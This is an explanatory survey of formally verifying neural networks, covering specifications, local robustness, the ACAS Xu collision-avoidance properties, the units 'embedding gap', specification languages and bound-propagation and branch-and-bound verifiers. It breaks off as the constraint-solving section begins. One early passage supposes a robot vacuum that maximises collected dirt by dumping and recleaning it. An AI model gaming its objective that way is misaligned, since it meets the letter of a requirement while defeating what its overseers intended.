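# Verifying learned models: specifications, proofs, abstractions and correct implementations

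## What does it mean to verify a learned model?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computing system behaves as a precise description requires. Engineers use it routinely in chip design, and they have used it to find bugs in device drivers and security holes in other software. Learned models are harder to verify. A programmer who writes a sorting routine intends it to do something specific, and a reader can check the code against that intention line by line. A neural network that detects pedestrians is produced by a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs on example images match the labels people gave them. Nobody chose those numbers individually or wrote down what a pedestrian is. The trained network is still a definite mathematical function, so people can prove things about it. The difficulty is in deciding what to prove and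 completing the proof for such a large function.

### Three inputs and two answers

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sets out the usual form of a verification task. The inputs are a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. A precise mathematical statement of such a property is called a specification. The verifier is a program that determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does, some verifiers also produce a proof that other people can check. If not, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, a concrete input or run in which the system violates Φ, which an engineer can replay to find the fault.

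The seL4 kernel is an example of conventional software that has been successfully verified. A kernel is the core of an operating system and allocates memory and processor time to all other programs. In this case, S is the kernel, Φ is a formal description of what it must do, and E is a model of the hardware it runs on. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cite seL4 as a complete, general-purpose kernel that has been mathematically checked against its specification, giving a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

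Any such guarantee is conditional. Russell and colleagues write the general form of a verification theorem as an if-then statement: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can therefore still go wrong in two ways. The assumptions may be false where the system is used, which is a bigger worry for a robot in a street than for a kernel on a known processor. Or the system may meet its requirements, but the requirements may be bad. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it can score highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A proof that it meets the requirement would be correct but useless. No verifier can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check the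 requirement.

### A network and its specification

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies a simple function f, so it computes f(Ax + b). Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that the network is a function N from inputs to outputs.

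Bollig (2026) compares two tiny networks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. Each feeds two numbers to three ReLU units and combines the results. In the first network, the units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The last two terms combine to x₂, so it is easy to see that the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, the larger of the two inputs. The second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. Given (3, 2) it returns 3.049, given (4, 9) it returns 9.026, and given (4, 93) it returns 92.79.

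That looks like a slightly noisy maximum. To turn the hunch into something a verifier can settle, one writes a specification in two halves. The input condition picks out the inputs that matter, and the output condition states what must hold of the result (it may refer back to the input, as it does here). The verification problem for networks is then whether every input that meets the input condition gives an output that meets the output condition. In symbols:

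for all x: if P(x), then Q(x, N(x)).

If the input condition is "any two real numbers" and the output condition is "within 0.25 of the larger one", the network meets the output condition at all three of Bollig's sample points but not at (−5, −5). There, none of the three units receives a positive sum, so they all output zero and the network returns only the last layer's bias, 0.07, when the right answer is −5. This counterexample shows that the property is false.

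If the inputs are restricted to numbers between 0 and 1, the output of the network with the same weights is always within 0.15 of the maximum, and the proof is short. Each unit is either on or off, which divides the square of permitted inputs into three pieces. The error is linear on each piece, so its extreme values lie at the corners. The worst corner is (1, 0), where the network returns about 1.148 instead of 1. Checking a few corners therefore proves the bound for infinitely many inputs, though extending this reasoning to networks with thousands of units takes much cleverer algorithms.

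A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns no answer, which is inconvenient but not misleading. An unsound verifier may certify a network that has a counterexample.

For ReLU networks, verification can be both sound and complete, at least in principle. Bollig shows how to translate the network and its specification into a single formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums and comparisons that also allows "for all" and "there exists" over the real numbers. Some algorithm decides every formula of that logic correctly, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast, and real networks can have millions of parameters. Once the network is part of a car, even the guarantee in principle is lost. Seshia and colleagues point out that for linear hybrid systems, a standard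 kind of model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a given state. Researchers then have to find easier classes of problem or use methods that are incomplete or unsound. Seshia and colleagues also count simulation guided by a formal specification as "formal verification". Such a simulation can find violations but proves nothing when it finds none, so a reader can't assume that the term implies a proof.

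Local robustness can be specified without defining a pedestrian. A classifier typically outputs one number per class and picks the class with the largest number. It is locally robust at a chosen input x₀, within a distance ε, if it gives the same answer as at x₀ for every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The bound on the distance is the input condition, and the unchanged answer is the output condition. The answer at x₀ doesn't have to be correct, so a network that labels every picture "dog" is locally robust everywhere.

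### A correct algorithm and a correct model

Verifying a learning system can mean either of two things. The first is showing that the training program correctly implements the learning algorithm, for example that it computes the right derivatives and updates the weights by the textbook formula. This is ordinary software verification, because people wrote the program and know what it is supposed to do. The second is showing that the trained model satisfies a specification.

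Neither claim implies the other. Flawless training code, run on photographs all taken in daylight, can produce a detector that misses pedestrians at night. Conversely, a training program with a bug in it can still produce weights that meet the specification, and a proof about those weights holds wherever they came from. (It holds for the network as a function on real numbers. The hardware computes with rounded ones, which is a further gap.)

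Learning theory partly connects the two. Its "probably approximately correct" bounds typically state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's error rate is at most ε. Such a theorem still allows the model to be wrong in up to a fraction ε of cases, and allows up to a δ chance that a bad training sample led to a worse model. Russell and colleagues say that most of these theorems concern somewhat unrealistic settings, such as examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that they need prohibitively large samples to give a meaningful guarantee.

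Developers usually test a learned model on held-out data, meaning examples they kept out of training. Such a test can refute a claim about the model, since a single failure on an input that satisfies the input condition is a counterexample, but it cannot show that the claim holds for every input. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out images. If the images were independent draws, this result supports, at 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about 0.03 percent on images drawn in the same way. At thirty frames a second, an error rate of 0.03 percent would still mean a wrong frame about every two minutes. Any test set also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values, a number with more than four million digits. Wing (2021) says in *Trustworthy AI* that the main advantage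 of proof is that it covers a whole domain at once, whereas testing goes through inputs one at a time and can never finish.

A held-out set may also contain hardly any of the inputs that do harm. Seshia and colleagues cite work in which classifiers failed after changes to the input so small that a person might not notice them. In Wing's examples, a classifier no longer recognises a stop sign after someone adds graffiti, and another calls a benign skin lesion malignant after someone adds noise to the image. An attacker searches for such inputs, which would rarely turn up in a random sample of ordinary photographs.

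Held-out accuracy is even weaker evidence that the training program is correct. A bug may lower accuracy by a point or two, and nobody knows what accuracy the correct program would have reached, so a good score doesn't rule out a bug.

Proving that a learned model has a property for every input is difficult partly because someone must decide which inputs to include. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and it doesn't matter how a pedestrian detector classifies them. Wing proposes that verifiers of learned models take an explicit description D of the data as an input, much as they take E for conventional systems, and that D cover both available and unseen data. The property would then have to hold only for distributions that real-world phenomena produce. Wing also notes that this may be circular, since the assumptions about unseen data may well be the same ones used to build the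 model. Statisticians could check D by separate means, or people could start with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refine it. Either way, someone has to write D, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than D is.

### The programme of 2016

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* began in July 2016 as a short white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University on safety and control for AI. Revised versions followed in October 2017 and 2020, and *Communications of the ACM* published a journal version in July 2022. The 2016 paper is an argument about what is missing, with no new theorem or experiment. Much of the argument follows from S, E and Φ, each of which becomes hard to write down once a system learns.

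The environment E of a car in rush-hour traffic has no clear boundary, and nobody can list the variables that matter. The standard remedy is to let E include every behaviour that might occur, but if the other cars may do anything at all, the verifier will always report a crash, which makes its reports useless. The system S may change as new data arrive, and a large network is difficult to model even when its developers freeze it. The specification Φ is also hard to write. Seshia and colleagues ask what it would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and have no direct answer. Bollig similarly argues that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat would probably not need the network.

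The white paper lists five challenges and gives a principle for addressing each. The 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* has a somewhat different list.

| Challenge | Principle in 2016 | Change by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment E | Derive from the system itself the assumptions it relies on, and monitor them while it runs | Adds probabilistic models, and models of human behaviour learned from data |
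| Writing the specification Φ | Specify end-to-end behaviour; mine a likely specification for the component | Adds specifications that combine true-or-false conditions with numerical scores |
| Modelling a system S that learns | Develop abstractions of learned components, and explanations from them | Adds analysis in terms of meaningful features, such as where the cars are, in place of pixels |
| Generating training and test data | Randomised algorithms whose outputs obey formal constraints | Joined with scaling in one challenge |
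| Scaling up the verification engines | New engines for run-time, quantitative and learning-based verification | Adds compositional reasoning, which builds a proof about the whole from proofs about the parts |
| Building systems that are correct by construction | Not on the list | New: synthesise components from specifications, and add safeguards at run time |

The programme soon reached people who worked on AI safety more generally. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) is a long catalogue of research topics that Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference. He wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its chapter on verification repeats the five principles of 2016. Mallah also explicitly distinguished the algorithm from the model. Data determine the behaviour of machine-learning software more than that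 of conventional software, so its verification needs provably correct learned models as well as provably correct implementations of the algorithms. Another underexplored challenge, Mallah wrote, is that the learner will change as new data come in.

The demand for provably correct models is reasonable, but nobody can yet meet it for a pedestrian detector, because "correct" has no definition there. Three ideas from the 2016 paper still allow some progress. An end-to-end specification describes what the whole system must do without referring to the learned component, for instance that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Specification mining infers a likely specification for the component from recorded behaviour, demonstrations or the trained model itself. Abstractions and explanations work on S instead of Φ. An abstraction is a simpler model that replaces the network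 in a proof, and an explanation accompanies a prediction and describes how it follows from the data and background knowledge.

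## What can be specified about a single learned component?

Researchers have written precise specifications for many networks, though nobody can write down what a correct pedestrian detector does. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, collects these specifications as test problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 25 sets of problems, on subjects from aircraft collision avoidance to malware detection. Each problem consists of a network, an input condition, an output condition and a time limit.

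How much an engineer can specify about a network's behaviour depends largely on whether a person can interpret its individual inputs. An engineer can say a good deal about what the network should do when a distance falls below 500 metres, but almost nothing about how it should respond if the 2,000th pixel gets slightly brighter.

### Local robustness

Local robustness means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a chosen input x₀. It is so common because it can be specified even when the inputs have no meaning. Verifiers need the property as a list of inequalities. Researchers often measure the distance by the largest change in any single input number, so the input condition bounds each number: x₀ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + ε. If the network picked class c at x₀, the output condition is that c scores higher than every other class.

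One VNN-COMP problem set applies this to two small Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Here ε is 1/255, so every value may move by up to one brightness step. For each of 100 images per network, the verifier must show that no combination of such changes alters the label.

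Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that research has concentrated on local robustness because it stays well defined for images and text, where people can rarely write a more specific property. They want languages that can express more than local robustness. Several networks with more meaningful inputs provide examples of more specific properties.

### The ACAS Xu networks

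ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). An early design stored the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Developers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks ten hand-written safety properties of these networks with a verifier of the same name.

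Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The outputs are five scores, one per advisory, and the lowest score wins. The first property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. With r, s, t and u standing for fixed numbers, it has the form:

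if ρ ≥ r, v_own ≥ s and v_int ≤ t, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most u.

The table gives some of the other properties in words, with the results from 2017.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Holds for 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Similar to property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Holds for 1 network, fails for 35 |
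| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead | The advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Each holds for all 42 networks tested |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | The advisory is "strong right" | Holds for the one network tested |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | The advisory is never a strong turn | Timeout on the one network tested |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | The advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails for the one network tested |

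The two properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers examined the counterexamples and judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong, and the researchers discovered this only because the verifier refuted it.

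ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify, because its inputs are five physical quantities and the lookup table provides a reference answer. Even so, the ten properties leave large parts of the input space unconstrained, and each concerns only a single advisory. Whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions depends on how both aircraft move, so collision avoidance is a property of the whole system.

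Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every change of up to 0.1 in each input. At the other two, a change of 0.05 or less could alter it. This sensitivity isn't necessarily a flaw, because the advisory has to change somewhere between "clear of conflict" and "strong right", and a network that was robust at every point would give the same advisory everywhere. The researchers therefore expected that people would have to set the acceptable ε separately for each point.

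They also proposed a global version that avoids this difficulty by comparing scores instead of advisories. For any two inputs within δ of each other, each score may differ by at most ε, so the advisory can still switch when one score gradually overtakes another. Verification has to consider two copies of the network over the whole input space, and in 2017 this worked only for small networks.

### Error bounds and monotonicity

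A database index records where each item is stored. A learned index replaces the usual search structure with a network that predicts an item's position from its key. Here the right answer is known for every stored key, so people can specify the component almost completely. In the VNN-COMP problem set for computer systems, the specification of a learned index is a collection of paired intervals of the form:

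if a ≤ k ≤ b, then l ≤ N(k) ≤ u.

The prediction doesn't have to be exact. If the verifier proves that it is never off by more than 50 positions, the database is certain to find the item by searching the predicted position and the 50 positions on either side.

The same problem set includes networks that estimate how many rows of a database match a query, and networks that choose the quality of a video stream. These have error bounds too, and they must also be monotone:

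for all x and x′: if x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′).

An engineer can require that a model estimating how many rows a database query matches be monotone, so that its estimate for people aged 30 to 50 is never lower than its estimate for people aged 30 to 40. The engineer doesn't need to know how many rows match either query. Monotonicity alone is a weak requirement, since an estimator that is always a thousand times too high can still be monotone. For networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, Collins Aerospace contributed specifications that combine robustness and monotonicity around sample points with a few if-then rules, which give an expected range of lifetimes for a range of sensor readings.

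The learned indexes in the competition are simplified. A real one may consist of several networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction determines which network to use next. Verifiers couldn't easily handle this switch, so the competition problems use one larger network instead. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original tree.

### Certificates for a whole state space

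The cersyve benchmark, which is also part of VNN-COMP, contains specifications that have to hold for every state of a controlled machine, within fixed bounds on each state variable. The network to verify is a safety certificate. It assigns a number V(x) to each state x, and by a common convention the states with V(x) ≤ 0 are the ones it marks as safe. Kaulen and colleagues describe two requirements, constraint satisfaction and forward invariance. With that convention they are:

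if V(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint;

if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the state one step later.

Together they guarantee that a machine starting in a marked state will always satisfy the constraint, because every marked state satisfies it and every step from a marked state leads to another. This is much stronger than robustness around a few samples. To make the guarantee checkable, the benchmark merges the certificate, the controller and a model of the machine's motion into a single network.

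The guarantee depends on that model of motion, so it may fail on a real machine that moves differently. The two requirements also don't ensure that the certificate is useful. A certificate that marks no states satisfies both, because neither can fail without a marked state. The nine control tasks are also small, with two to six state variables and networks of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. By comparison, the largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

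### Why perception is harder

Even for a tiny image classifier with unlimited computing time, nobody could write the input condition "the picture shows a pedestrian". It would have to be a formula about brightness values that is true of people in raincoats, people behind parked cars and people at dusk, but false of statues and posters. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) say in *Vehicle* that their specification language isn't currently easy to apply to computer vision and natural language, because those fields lack clearly defined criteria for correctness.

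Researchers fall back on local robustness, which leaves two large gaps. First, a network can be robustly wrong, because a wrong label can be just as stable as a right one. The two Vision Transformers described above classify only about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly. A stricter version of local robustness requires the network to give the same label that a person gave the image. Proving this version establishes that the network is right throughout the neighbourhood, but someone has to label the image at its centre first.

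The proofs also don't cover inputs outside the neighbourhoods. If a camera turns so that the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along any sharp edge can change by far more than one brightness step. The new picture is then outside the region with ε = 1/255, so a proof about one video frame may not cover the next frame of the same scene.

The MetaRoom benchmark is an attempt to define the neighbourhood more sensibly, by how far a robot's camera moves. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to compute the pictures that the camera would record as it slides along one axis or turns about another. The input condition bounds each pixel by the lowest and highest values it takes in these pictures. The output condition requires the classifier, which distinguishes 20 kinds of object, to keep the label it gives at the starting position.

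This is a more meaningful specification, but the movements are tiny, of the order of 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds. If each proof covers that distance on either side of a starting position, one metre of travel along a single axis would take 50,000 proofs, and these would cover only one object seen from one direction. The movements are this small partly because bounds on individual pixels also allow many images that no camera position would produce, so the verifier has to prove more than the camera movement requires.

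Another approach is to generate the images with a learned network. In another VNN-COMP problem set, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires that when the requested distance lies in a small interval, the estimate lies in a slightly wider interval with the same centre. This leaves only five inputs, and they have a meaning. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It would also hold if the generator drew the vehicle too close and the second network made the matching mistake, because the specification does not refer to a real vehicle.

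### A proof in the wrong units

Even when engineers know exactly what to require, they may apply the requirement to the wrong numbers. Networks usually train better when all inputs have similar ranges, so a program typically rescales ("normalises") measurements, for example to the interval from 0 to 1, before passing them to the network. Alberti and colleagues note that this step often happens at run time, outside the network.

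Suppose a network controls the brakes of a train with a top speed of 50 metres per second. A program divides the train's speed v by 50 to get z, and the network computes ReLU(2z − 1), where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. The engineers require a braking command of at least 0.5 at any speed of 30 metres per second or more. The network violates this requirement, because at 30 metres per second z is 0.6 and the command is only 0.2. The command doesn't reach 0.5 until the speed is 37.5 metres per second.

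Now suppose someone writes the input condition as z ≥ 30, forgetting that z is not in metres per second. The verifier correctly reports that the property holds, since the output is at least 59 whenever z ≥ 30. But z = 30 corresponds to 1,500 metres per second, so the proof covers only speeds that no train reaches. Adding the valid range 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 to the input condition doesn't expose the mistake by itself. No input can satisfy both conditions, so the property holds because there are no inputs to check. Asking the verifier separately whether any input satisfies the input condition would catch the mistake.

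The translation gets harder when inputs and outputs appear in the same condition. Daggitt and colleagues work through a simulated car that a network has to keep on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and the previous reading of the car's position, x and y, in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change in velocity. The requirement is:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

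The program normalises positions between −4 and 4 metres by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The bounds ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625 in the network's units, and the expression 2x − y becomes 16a − 8b − 4, where a and b are the normalised readings of x and y. Someone who converts the bounds but leaves 2x − y unchanged will check a different property, and the error is not obvious from the resulting list of decimals. With thousands of inputs, checking the conversion by hand is impractical.

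Daggitt and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. The engineer wants a property of the whole chain u(N(e(x))), where e converts measurements into inputs for the network N and u converts its outputs back. Because the verifier checks a property of N alone, someone has to show that this property implies the one the engineer wants, and there has been no practical method for doing so.

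### Languages for writing specifications

The common format for specifications is VNN-LIB, which most of the competition's problems use. A VNN-LIB query comes with a network in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a format that most machine-learning frameworks can write. The query describes a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. Version 1.0 was widely used even though much of it was undefined. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants, and no way to state whether numbers were real or floating-point. Version 1.0 also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of what a query means mathematically, and without one nobody can prove that a verifier answers the query correctly.

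Version 1.0 also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Monotonicity compares two runs of a network, so people had to merge two copies into one file before they could state it, and the verifier checked that merged file instead of the one that would be deployed.

VNN-LIB 2.0 supplies the missing definitions. A query can declare several networks, specify that two are identical or differ only in their weights, and refer to values inside a network. Every variable has a number type, such as 32-bit floating point. The type real explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, with the acknowledged risk that the result may be wrong for the program that runs. Defining the semantics was awkward because ONNX has no formal semantics either. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a network format has to provide and define VNN-LIB relative to that list.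 They formalised the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, which checks that the definitions fit together but not that any particular verifier follows them.

None of this solves the units problem. The types in VNN-LIB 2.0 record an array's number format and shape but not its units, so z ≥ 30 is a well-formed condition on the train's network. A user can avoid the mistake by building the division by 50 into the network file, but the standard doesn't require this.

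Daggitt and colleagues designed Vehicle, a higher-level language, for the embedding gap. The user writes the requirement in metres and the normalisation as a function in the same file. The compiler works out the conditions on the network's inputs, with bounds such as 0.09375 and 0.90625, and sends them to the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. From the same file, the compiler can also produce a training objective that penalises violations, and an Agda statement of the result for use in a proof about the car. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification are sound, but have not formalised the export to Agda. Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, so it rejects, for example, a property that multiplies two unknowns.

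Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used Vehicle for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. The network's inputs are the drug concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The researchers defined a combined function f that first normalises these values and then applies the network, so that they could state the property in clinical units. For a patient whose current concentration c is at most the safe limit C, it amounts to:

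c + k · f(c) ≤ C,

where k is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose, which varies from patient to patient, and the patient's other measurements are fixed. The specification loads its normalisation constants from a file so that they match the ones used in training. This is a sensible precaution, because a specification with the right units and outdated constants would describe a different system.

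CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, also lets users write arithmetic on inputs and outputs around a network. It extends WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs, and sends problems to nine verification tools. One of its examples says that two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 0.125:

for all x in [0, 1]⁵: |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ 0.125.

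This would be useful for checking that a compressed network still behaves like the original. Most verifiers accept only simple bounds on a single network, so CAISAR adds the extra arithmetic to the network's graph of operations and passes the edited graph to the verifier. Vehicle instead rewrites the conditions algebraically and leaves the network unchanged.

Alberti and colleagues say CAISAR bridges the embedding gap, but Daggitt and colleagues say it doesn't solve the problem. The two teams seem to mean somewhat different things. CAISAR lets a user write the normalisation explicitly, which is enough to prevent the mistake with the train. Daggitt and colleagues also want the result to carry over into a proof about the surrounding program, and Vehicle's export to proof assistants is designed for this.

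Neither language rules out the units mistake. In Vehicle's published car example, a position in metres and a normalised position have the same type, a pair of rational numbers, so the compiler would still accept the specification if the author forgot to call the normalising function. But the bounds in metres and the conversion appear a few lines apart in a short file, so an engineer who knows nothing about neural networks has a fair chance of noticing the omission.

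## How does a verifier prove a property of a neural network?

A verifier can't run the network on every permitted input, so it calculates with whole sets of inputs, or treats the network as a system of equations to solve. The main methods all fit on a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The input condition is that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the output condition is y ≤ 1.5. At most one of the two units is above zero for any input, so y equals |x₁ − x₂|. This is never more than 1, so the property holds. An algorithm has to establish this from the weights, using steps that also work on networks people can't interpret.

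Many verifiers begin by looking for a counterexample, since a single one disproves the property. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input a small step towards a violation and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. From (0.6, 0.4), this search reaches the corner (1, 0) and stops there with y = 1. Failing to find a counterexample this way doesn't prove the property, because on a larger network the search can get stuck even when a counterexample exists elsewhere.

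### Interval bounds

The simplest way to attempt a proof is to compute a range for every unit, layer by layer. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁. Each ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the attempt fails.

The bound is correct but loose. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x₁ − x₂ to equal both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit and discards the relation between them. This produces a false alarm, an apparent violation that no input causes. Interval bounds are sound, because the true value always lies inside the computed range, but they are incomplete. They are also fast to compute, taking little more computation than running the network twice.

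### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the relation between the units by bounding each one with a formula instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the property is proved with room to spare.

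In general, suppose earlier calculations have shown that a unit's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and outputs z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. Researchers call such units stable, and they need no approximation. For an unstable unit, with l below zero and u above it, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

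The CROWN algorithm applies these lines from the output backwards. To find an upper bound on the output, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. It replaces each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear formula in the inputs to that layer, which are weighted sums of the layer before. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. It then maximizes the formula over a box of inputs by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

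The slope α can be chosen freely, but a bad choice gives a loose bound. In the small network, slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second give the lower bound y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which only shows that y is at least −1. With equal slopes the inputs cancel again and y ≥ 0, which is exact. An extension called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that give good bounds. It is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes this verifier and its competitors. The same scheme works for sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions if they can be enclosed between lines, and this is how α,β-CROWN handles Transformers.

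Even the best linear bounds can fail to prove a true property. For example, suppose the output condition is y + x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.5 instead. The left side equals twice the larger input, so it never exceeds 2 and the property holds. But the linear upper bound is 1 + x₁ + x₂, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Choosing other lines doesn't help, because any line that stays above ReLU from −1 to 1 has a height of at least ½ at zero. Both units receive zero at (1, 1), so the bound there is always at least 3.

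### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit receives a number between 0 and 1 and the second a number between −1 and 0. The second unit therefore outputs 0, and even plain intervals give y ≤ 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the units swap roles and the bound is the same. These cases cover every input, so they prove the original property, y ≤ 1.5. They also prove the harder property. When x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂, so y + x₁ + x₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2.

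The verifier has to use the case assumption in every bound it computes. If it assumes the first unit is on but still bounds the second over the whole square of inputs, it gets 1 + 1 = 2 again. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for carrying such assumptions through the linear bounds efficiently.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x₁ in half, then where x₁ ≤ 0.5 the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half, so the verifier proves the property without fixing any unit's sign. Splitting inputs works well for networks like those of ACAS Xu, which have five inputs. It is infeasible for an image with 3,072 pixel values, because halving every range once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

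Branch and bound repeats this division automatically. The verifier first bounds the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it runs the network on a candidate counterexample obtained from the bound. If that input violates the property, the search ends. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part. For a ReLU network, fixing the sign of every unit leaves a linear function, so the method is both sound and complete if it uses exact arithmetic and checks these linear cases exactly.

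*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) traces a branch-and-bound search on a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers, whose output should never fall below −2.5. The verifier gives each subproblem a score that indicates how far its bound is from a violation, and a positive score means that part is proved. The whole problem scores −2.1 and its two halves score −1.8 and −2, all false alarms. Of the four quarters, two score 0.4 and are proved, one scores −0.3 and is another false alarm, and one scores −1.4 and contains a real counterexample.

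The usual search handles subproblems in the order it created them. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, Oliva, that first tries the ones that look most likely to contain a counterexample. In the example, it expands the half with −2 before the half with −1.8 and finds the counterexample two subproblems sooner. They report speedups of up to 80 times over existing tools on 690 problems with small image classifiers. The gain comes mainly on false properties, because the verifier must finish every branch to prove a true one, so the order makes little difference there.

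### Constraint solving

A constraint solver instead searches for a counterexample. It takes the network's equations and the input condition, adds the negation of the output condition (here y > 1.5), and looks for values that satisfy all of them. If none exist, the property holds.

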